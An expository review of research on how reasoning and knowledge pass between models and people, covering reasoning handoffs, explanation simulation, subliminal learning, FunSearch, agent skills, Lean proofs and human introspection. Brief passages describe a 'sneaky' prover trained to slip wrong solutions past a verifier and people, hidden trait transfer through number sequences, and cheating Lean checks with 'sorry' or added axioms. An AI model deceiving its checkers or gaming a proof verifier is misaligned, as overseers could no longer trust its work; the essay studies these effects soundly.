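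Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare also rated texts from two single models and two ensembles. They tended to find a text clearer if it led models to agree, and clarity was more strongly linked to this agreement than to accuracy. Four sources are too few to establish a pattern, and the participants did not have to use the texts to calculate anything.

### Copying the answer or continuing the work

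A receiver may succeed because the text contains the answer, because it contains a useful start, or because the receiver could have solved the problem anyway. To separate these possibilities, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, divided each provider's text into ten parts and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. Three stronger models wrote the texts and four weaker ones received them.

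At each stage, the receiver answered in two ways. In *force-answer* mode, the researchers marked the reasoning as finished and asked for the final answer immediately, so the receiver had to rely on the existing text and whatever it could work out without writing more. In *free-generation* mode, the receiver could continue the reasoning before answering. This mode tests whether an unfinished text is a good starting point, but the result also depends on the receiver's own skill.

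Cheng and colleagues used three sets of problems. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on knowledge. ZebraLogic has puzzles that give clues for working out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which phone.

| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers' accuracy with their own reasoning | 16–46% | 41–63% | 8–62% |
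| Average gap to the provider's accuracy, given the whole text | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |
| First successes before the full answer appeared, force-answer | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| First successes before the full answer appeared, free-generation | 88.1% | not reported | 77.1% |

When given the whole text, the receivers did almost as well as the providers. On AIME, however, the force-answer results suggest that they were mostly copying the answer. In 94.5 per cent of the cases where a receiver succeeded, it first did so at or after the point where the correct number appeared in the text. All four receivers also improved at nearly the same points, which makes sense if they were all copying the same number.

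When the receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1 per cent of first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared. Both percentages cover only problems that the provider solved and the receiver got right at some stage. Receivers may have been able to solve some of these problems with no text, and a receiver had about ten chances at each problem, so some first successes could be luck.

Cheng and colleagues' method of detecting answers could also affect these figures, because it counted an answer as present whenever the correct number appeared by itself anywhere in the text. If the answer is 12, a 12 in an early step would count even though the provider had not finished. This would overstate how common copying was in force-answer mode and understate how common early successes were in free-generation mode.

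A closer analysis gives better evidence that the unfinished texts helped. It examined 494 AIME cases in which a receiver failed without a text but succeeded with an unfinished one that did not yet contain the answer. A language model judged that the text had mainly supplied an approach to the problem in 235 cases and intermediate results in 234, while the other 25 were unclear. The researchers checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 42.

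One of the approaches concerned a game in which two players take turns to remove 1 or 4 tokens, and the question was when the second player can force a win. The provider had written that a position is lost if removing 1 token and removing 4 tokens both leave the opponent in a winning position. From this rule, a receiver can work out that the player to move loses with 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 or 12 tokens, and see that the pattern repeats every five. In another problem, the provider had already reduced a complicated equation to

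100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000,

so the receiver could start from there.

On MMLU-Pro, the receivers performed differently before they had seen any of the provider's text, and their ranking stayed roughly the same for much of it. Many of their successes probably came from what they already knew. ZebraLogic is different because its answer has many parts. In force-answer mode, the text contained an average of 82.8 per cent of the correct parts when a receiver first solved the puzzle. In free-generation mode, the average was only 37.7 per cent, because the receiver could use the clues to fill in the rest.

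These results also help explain the medical calculations. Pal and colleagues gave their receivers a finished reasoning text with the answer removed, which is close to force-answer mode. Receivers in that mode almost never succeeded on AIME. The medical texts probably worked better because they often left only a short calculation.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement among receivers can show when a provider has written enough. On AIME in force-answer mode, stopping as soon as two receivers agreed gave accuracy 27 percentage points below the provider's own. Waiting until all four had agreed at two stages in a row gave accuracy slightly above the provider's, but used 82 per cent of the text, and by then the answer had usually appeared.

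### Taking over from a related or unrelated model

Models from the same developer might be better able to use each other's reasoning. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,000 mathematics problems with two model families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One model wrote a solution, the researchers cut it at three points, and a smaller model finished it from each point. They chose the points by surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word was under the first model. At the 25 per cent point, for example, the text had accumulated a quarter of its total surprisal.

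| Receiver | Provider | Receiver alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 1B | Llama 70B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer between models is fragile and that belonging to the same family is decisive. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Llama 8B was less accurate when given a short opening than when working alone, whichever model had written the opening. But it gained 16 points from three-quarters of Gemma's text and only about 2 from the same share of the larger Llama model's text. Both receiving models did better with Gemma's text at every length tested, so which model wrote the text mattered more than whether it came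 from the same family.

Part of the reason may be that Gemma 4B was better at the problems, solving 68.1 per cent of them alone compared with Llama 70B's 60.8 per cent. The longest texts may also have contained the answer, since Lu and colleagues did not remove answers from the texts.

The researchers pasted the text into the user's message after the question, without telling the receiver what it was, which may have made transfer look more fragile than it is. Cheng and colleagues put the text where the receiver's own reasoning would go, and even unrelated receivers could continue it. But the two studies used different models and problems, so comparing them cannot show how much the placement mattered.

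### Predicting the answer to a different question

In all these experiments, the receiver answers the same question that the text discusses, so they are a limited test of whether another system can use the decision procedure. If a lender's model writes out why it refused one applicant, a second model could reach the same decision about her without being able to decide the next application.

Counterfactual simulation comes closer to testing whether another system can use an explanation, because the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses this method to compare six kinds of explanation. Three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which had no answer in the passage. GPT-5 mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer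 to another about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

The models wrote two of the explanations themselves, one before the answer as a chain of thought and one after it. The others were causal reports. For these, a separate method changed parts of the passage to find which sentence and which word had most affected the answer, and a template or a language model turned the result into prose.

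| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Causal report reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The ranges cover the three models. Rewording the causal reports made them more fluent but much less useful. The gain from the influential sentence also depended on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, that gain fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from the chain of thought fell only from 24.0 to 17.9.

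Some of these gains probably came from information about the passage rather than about the model. According to the paper, the observer sees the original input, but the published prompts contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. An observer that cannot see the passage would benefit from any explanation that quotes it. In one example, the observer guessed 1890 when predicting a model's answer about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Given the chain of thought, which stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

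A random sentence from the passage improved predictions about Llama by 4.5 points, so merely seeing more of the passage helped. The most influential sentence helped nearly four times as much, which is evidence that the choice of sentence mattered. However, a sentence that answers one question may also be more relevant than a random one to a similar question.

In the cross-model test, the researchers gave the observer one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. The test showed that little of the benefit was specific to one model.

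| Source of the chain of thought | Gain when predicting Llama | Gain when predicting Mistral | Gain when predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

A model's own reasoning was always the best guide to its answers, but another model's reasoning helped almost as much, improving predictions by an average of 19.6 points compared with 21.5. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from something the models shared, such as the content of the passage or a sensible way of reading it. An observer could predict these models fairly well while learning almost nothing about how they differed.

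The researchers also tested whether a receiver could learn from explanations and later answer without them. They trained two copies of a small Qwen model, the students, to imitate a larger model, the teacher. One student learned from the teacher's answers alone, and the other from its answers and explanations. Both then answered new questions without explanations.

Learning from chains of thought raised the student's agreement with Llama's answers by 15.3 points and with Mistral's by 3.3 points. Learning from the most influential sentences changed agreement by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Those sentences had helped an observer that could read them while making a prediction, but they did not teach the student anything it could use later. The chains of thought may have taught the student to read passages more carefully, as the teacher also did, rather than to imitate the teacher's particular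 habits.

### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

Training can also pass on a trait that the text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", even though its training data did not mention them.

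Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in a small Gemma model. It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models, and it is hard to tell whether the same explanation covers the GPT results.

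If the numbers carry the trait, only training can extract it. A person who read them would not learn that the teacher liked cats, and a conventional program could not recover the preference by following them as instructions. This is an extreme case of distillation, and it means that a student's success after training on a teacher's explanations is weak evidence that the explanations state what the student learned. Researchers could check by training another student on texts of the same length and style that give the wrong reasons.

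### Teaching grandmasters by example

Humans can learn a skill from examples without a full statement of it, although their weights cannot be adjusted. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the world's best chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

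Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network's activations, without deciding in advance what the concepts should be. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines that it considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that gives every position a score. To calculate the score, they multiplied each activation by the matching number in v and added up the results. For a plan that builds something up, such as the activity of a player's pieces, the score should be higher along the preferred line:

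v · z⁺ > v · z⁻,

where z⁺ stands for the activations at one step of the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is the other way round. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so the method chooses the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most of them to zero.

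A list found this way might be meaningless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered the candidates twice. They first checked whether another AI system that did not know the concept played such positions better after studying examples of it. A random list should produce no improvement. They then kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. This second filter shows that a concept was unusual in the games they compared, though a grandmaster might still know an idea that rarely appears in play.

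They found positions in which AlphaZero's plan used one of the remaining concepts and presented them as puzzles with solutions. They did not try to turn the concepts into written rules, and warned that labelling them would oversimplify them. In one position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

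Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, studied examples of AlphaZero's play and tried to apply the same ideas. Schut and colleagues report that the results "suggest an improvement" in the grandmasters' ability to find the moves AlphaZero chose after the teaching, compared with before. The players' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated the plans.

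Four grandmasters are too few to show how well the method would work for other players, and comparing them before and after practice cannot by itself show what caused their improvement. They may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned to consider quieter and more surprising moves whenever a puzzle came from AlphaZero. To test this, another group could practice for the same amount of time on AlphaZero positions that do not share a concept. If that group improved just as much, the concepts would not be the reason.

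The examples were only partly portable, because the grandmasters had to draw on decades of chess experience to work out the common idea themselves. A beginner who saw the same queen retreat would probably notice the move without learning the idea behind it.

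## Programs, instructions and proofs that models write for others

AlphaZero cannot explain its plans in words, so Schut and colleagues had to teach those plans by example. Language models can write programs, instructions and proofs, which other systems already use. Some of these contain knowledge the model had before it began to write. Others come from a long search and can work even if they contain nothing the model already knew.

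### Programs found by search

FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind, pairs a language model that suggests programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to *bin packing*, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the paper's version, each item must be placed as soon as it arrives. A common rule called best fit puts the item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

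The researchers wrote everything except the function that chooses a bin, and supplied best fit as the first version of that function. FunSearch shows the language model two earlier versions, with the better one last, and asks it to write the next one. The evaluator runs the new version on sample problems, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. Short, high-scoring versions are the most likely to appear in later prompts. The published results took roughly a million suggestions.

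Several of the programs that FunSearch found share one strategy. This simplified version is not FunSearch's own code, but it shows the idea:

```
def choose_bin(item, gaps):      # gaps: space left in each open bin
    fits = [g for g in gaps if g >= item]
    if not fits:
        return "open a new bin"
    tightest = min(fits)
    if tightest - item <= 2:
        return tightest
    return max(fits)
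```

Suppose that no item is smaller than 20, that an item of size 30 arrives, and that the two open bins have 45 and 90 units of space left. Best fit puts the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15 that no later item can fill. The program above puts it in the second bin, leaving 60. If a third bin had 31 units left, both rules would use it. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's program used 0.03 per cent more.

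A warehouse could run such a program without the language model that suggested it, but it is less clear how much a person learns from reading the program. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) finds that even experts have difficulty interpreting the programs. It also reports that nobody had studied bin packing with some of these mixtures of item sizes before, so beating the standard rules on them is weak evidence of a mathematical discovery.

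Reading the code was more useful in a problem about *cap sets*. A cap set here is a collection of eight-digit lists, made up of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The task is to find the largest such collection among the 6,561 possible lists. The researchers' program goes through the lists in some order and keeps each one that does not break the rule, so the order determines the result. In numerical order, the program keeps only the 256 lists without a 2. FunSearch found a ranking function that gives 512. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

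The researchers noticed that the function checks whether a digit matches the one at the same distance from the other end of the list. This helped them construct the 512 lists by hand. In a related problem, the code treated 12 positions as four groups of three. They then searched only for solutions with that symmetry, which raised the proven minimum for the long-run growth of cap sets to a factor of 2.2202 per extra digit. The minimum had been 2.2180 before FunSearch and 2.2184 after its first result, and the proven maximum is 2.756.

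The program therefore taught the researchers something, but it probably does not record something the language model knew. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model uses little information about the problem and mainly supplies varied, valid code with an occasional interesting idea. Only four of 140 runs found the 512 lists. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes the method as a form of enumerative search, in which a system generates candidates and tests them. The model did contribute, since the researchers could not find the same solutions to the related problem with random changes to code. A Breakout program that a model writes in one attempt is better evidence of what the model knows, because no evaluator has selected it from a million others.

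AlphaEvolve (2025) generalises the method. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically provides. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and that it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

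Some of the knowledge in these programs comes from the people who set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Instructions for agents

Many jobs are too loosely defined for this kind of search. For work such as analysing laboratory data or company filings, developers write *skills*, folders of instructions that may also hold scripts, templates and examples. An *agent*, a language model that can run commands and edit files, opens the folder when a task needs it. Different models can use the same skill because it is made of files, not model weights.

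*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks with automatic pass-or-fail tests. It tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. On average, these passed 33.9 per cent of the tasks without skills and 50.5 per cent with curated skills, which contributors had taken from public collections or based on their own experience. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

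Three of the combinations also wrote their own skills and then tried to solve the tasks with only those.

| Model and software | Passed without skills | Change with its own skills | Change with curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

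Bad advice explains only part of the loss. Some skills contained wrong advice, stated confidently, but in other cases the agent never found the files it had written, or it wrote skills instead of working on the task. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark, which used different models and a somewhat different set of tasks.

A model can learn little from instructions it wrote itself, so this is a poor test of whether models can pass on knowledge. The curated skills could supply new information, and they helped most in fields where the models had probably seen fewer worked procedures. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5 per cent.

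SkillsBench tested model-written skills only on the model that wrote them, so its results don't show whether those skills would help another model. A better test would give a strong model's skills to a weaker one. The curated skills helped every model, so the format is portable, but people presumably supplied most of the knowledge in them. The check for machine-written text covered only the task descriptions, so contributors may have drafted some of the curated skills with a model's help.

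Compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points respectively, while comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. Curated skills made results worse on 13 tasks, for example by prescribing an elaborate method where the agent's usual approach worked better. The most useful skills contained details that an agent could not infer, such as a quirk in a data source or the exact format of an output file. Li and colleagues did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so they cannot rule out that some of the gain came from a longer prompt.

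Newer methods have models improve skills over repeated rounds, but their published scores are hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses 87 SkillsBench tasks, and an earlier method, SkillRevise, used 86. Only 79 tasks are in both sets, and some of those had changed in the meantime.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A skill is only as reliable as its author, but a proof can be written so that its author does not matter. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. A very short example is:

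```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that a + b equals b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The part after it cites a general fact from Lean's library that Lean has already checked. Lean puts a and b into that fact, checks that the result matches the statement, and accepts the proof. If the statement were a − b = b − a, Lean would reject the same proof. Lean applies the same rules to every step of a long proof, so a proof it accepts from an error-prone model is as sound as one from a careful mathematician.

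An author can still cheat by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean take a missing step for granted, or by adding extra *axioms*, which are assumptions that need no proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) therefore count a proof as valid only if Lean accepts it without "sorry" or extra axioms. A person also has to read the statement being proved, because Lean cannot check whether it means what the author intended. For example, Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 equals 0 in its natural numbers, because they do not include negative numbers.

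In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. A day later, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it withdrew three because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him. Lean had verified one of those seven.

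About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that the other results may contain errors. Even where there is a Lean proof, a person needs to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this.

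Lean does not check the written argument in a manuscript either. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, p(x) is 1 and this product is −1. They asked Astra to write the argument in Lean. Astra corrected the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would be wrong.

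They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a paper and a Lean proof. At one step, the paper limits the size of a function by using four extra derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker at that step and leaves the paper's claim unchecked. The Lean proof may still be right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

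A Lean proof therefore only justifies a result. If the models did find two proofs of the same result, at least one is not a record of how they first reached it. Leech and colleagues point out that, for the October results, OpenAI published the prompts and a shortened summary of the model's attempts in only ten cases. OpenAI also said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

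A proof that any computer can check may also be of little use to people. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems, according to Infobae. The colleague could have used Lean to confirm that a result was true without learning why.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Most of what language models write has no Lean version, so a reader has to judge the text itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make solutions to school maths problems easier to check. They trained a larger model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a smaller model, the *verifier*, could judge correctly.

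The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover plays two roles. It earns the most reward in the helpful role for a correct solution that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for an incorrect solution that the verifier rates highly. In the basic version of the game, the rating affects the reward only if the solution suits the role, so a helpful prover earns more for a correct solution rated 0.6 than for an incorrect one rated 0.9. The researchers then retrain the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeat the process, which makes the verifier harder to fool.

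Training a prover only to get the right answer made it accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training for checkability kept the solutions readable, and the prover solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the one trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax", and it shrank in later rounds but did not disappear.

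Although only a small model judged the solutions during training, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, and a reader who sees one polished solution may not know which role the prover was playing. The method also relied on problems whose answers the researchers already knew, which are not the problems people most need a model's help with.

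Kirchner and colleagues note that a legible solution need not explain how the model reasoned. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 would count as a legible solution to 36 + 59, even if Claude did not add the numbers that way.

### Faces and writing style

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when a task has a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial improvement, and a self-contained piece of code to improve. In 2023 they thought that theorem proving did not fit these conditions, because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. Lean still does not score unfinished proofs, but newer models can often write complete ones, which Lean only has to accept or reject.

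Face recognition meets some of these conditions, since anyone with labelled photographs can score a program, and the score improves gradually as the program does. But there is probably no short program to find. As with handwritten digits, an accurate program would probably consist mostly of stored numbers, and a person could learn little from reading it. Written instructions to look for "a narrow nose and a high forehead" would help only a receiver that can already judge noses and foreheads, and thousands of people would still fit the description.

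Criteria for good writing style are hard to evaluate because no test independent of readers' taste can show that they are right. A model can easily write a page of them, such as preferring short sentences and concrete nouns, and another model can apply them. A publisher could score the criteria against one editor's past decisions, and a search might find rules that predict those decisions well. But those rules would describe that editor's taste, and another editor could reject all of them without making a mistake.

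## What people can say about their own decisions

An editor can usually say why she rejected a manuscript, but her stated reasons may not be what led her to reject it. Psychologists test such explanations by changing one thing about a situation and checking whether people mention its influence. Researchers test language models' explanations in much the same way.

### Explanations that an outsider could have guessed

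*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. The researchers had chosen eight of the pairs to suggest particular answers to later questions. For example, learning "ocean–moon" might make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the rate at which students gave the suggested answer from 10 to 20 per cent.

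The students then explained their answers. Nearly all could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But these reports did not match the real effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

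The experiment can detect an influence on the group, but not on any one student. If 10 per cent would have said "Tide" anyway, the pair made no difference to about half of those who said it, and for some of them their mothers may really have been the reason. Zhou and colleagues could ask a language model the same question again without the suggestion, but nobody can return a student to his state before he learned the list.

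In another of the experiments, 52 people judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause such a decision, using theories shared within their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. A guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have worked out why people generally enjoy parties. Such an explanation will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

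If that is so, an outsider should be able to explain a decision as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read an application for a counsellor's job. The application varied in five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed what the effects would be. The table gives correlations.

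| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' reports closely matched the observers' guesses and had little relation to the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a correct report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Binder and colleagues later used a similar standard for language models.

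Each of these correlations covers only five details and uses group averages, so it is weak evidence about how well any one reader understood her own thinking. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and made a claim that no evidence could refute. The last objection has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson attributed even correct reports to a theory that happened to fit. But their comparison with observers does make refutation possible, because people who consistently outperformed observers would count against the claim.

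Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that some participants may have denied that position affected them to avoid looking foolish. Their results show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are wrong in everyday life.

### Reasons for a choice that someone did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call *Telling More Than We Can Know* perhaps the most cited paper in the recent history of consciousness studies, but say that no experimental research programme had continued its work. They had developed a method that could detect when an individual gave a false explanation. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women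 and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of these pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen.

People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Including switches they first mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

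Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found the explanations for the wrong face just as detailed, confident and emotional as those for the face people had chosen. Some people named a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. But a few people's explanations still contained some trace of the original decision. They gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a photograph of a solemn face.

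Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss such switches even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects.

The experiment shows that a person can explain a choice fluently without consulting the choice itself, so confidence and detail are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. People may still have reasons for preferring one face to another.

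### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can reliably report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. The most direct method is to have them think aloud while they work, since they forget some steps if researchers wait until afterwards. Ericsson and Simon think people's reports are often wrong because researchers ask about things people never noticed, so they can only infer an answer. Someone comparing stockings, for example, is unlikely to pay attention to their position on the table, and would probably be guessing if asked about it.

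How much a person has to do to produce the report also matters. Repeating a number she is holding in mind takes no extra step, and describing a mental picture only requires putting it into words. Stating her motives may require her to select, interpret and infer, which can change the thinking she is supposed to describe.

A person who adds 36 and 59 in her head might say "15, carry the 1, then 9". She has to remember each of these intermediate results, so her account is probably faithful in a way that Claude's was not. But she cannot say how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can report intermediate results, and deny only that they can observe the operations that produce them. They describe a man who said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

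The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ericsson and Simon accept that people who explain their motives afterwards may be no more accurate than observers, and Nisbett and Wilson do not claim that their experiments rule out accurate reports from people who pay attention during the task. The remaining question is how much of a decision happens between the steps people can report. Those steps make up almost the whole procedure in long addition, but there may be no reportable steps in a choice between two faces.

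### How much each attribute counted

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied decisions between these extremes. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had influenced their choices. The researchers worked out each attribute's actual importance from the choices and compared it with the reports.

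The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists whom Morris and colleagues asked about the studies of homes predicted much lower correlations, averaging 0.44. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when the researchers excluded those people.

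People were less accurate about the method they had used. Some had weighed all the attributes, while others had gone by a single attribute or picked the option that was better on more attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their full method correctly, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing.

Morris and colleagues also paid observers to study another person's choices and work out the importance scores. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. The choosers may still have relied on general knowledge about themselves, such as the fact that they hate small homes, instead of observing how they decided. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate.

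The set-up made accurate reports easier because the table named every attribute and participants had instructions to notice how they were choosing. Ericsson and Simon would expect good reports under roughly these conditions. A person may know how much a home's size mattered when the table lists size, but still not know that she prefers whichever option is on the right.

Farber (2026), a college thesis on food choices, found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 participants correctly identified the attribute that mattered most in their choices, and random guessing among nine attributes would give about 11 per cent. But each participant made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that measuring nine importance scores takes about 100 choices, so some of Farber's participants may have been right about themselves and the measurement wrong.

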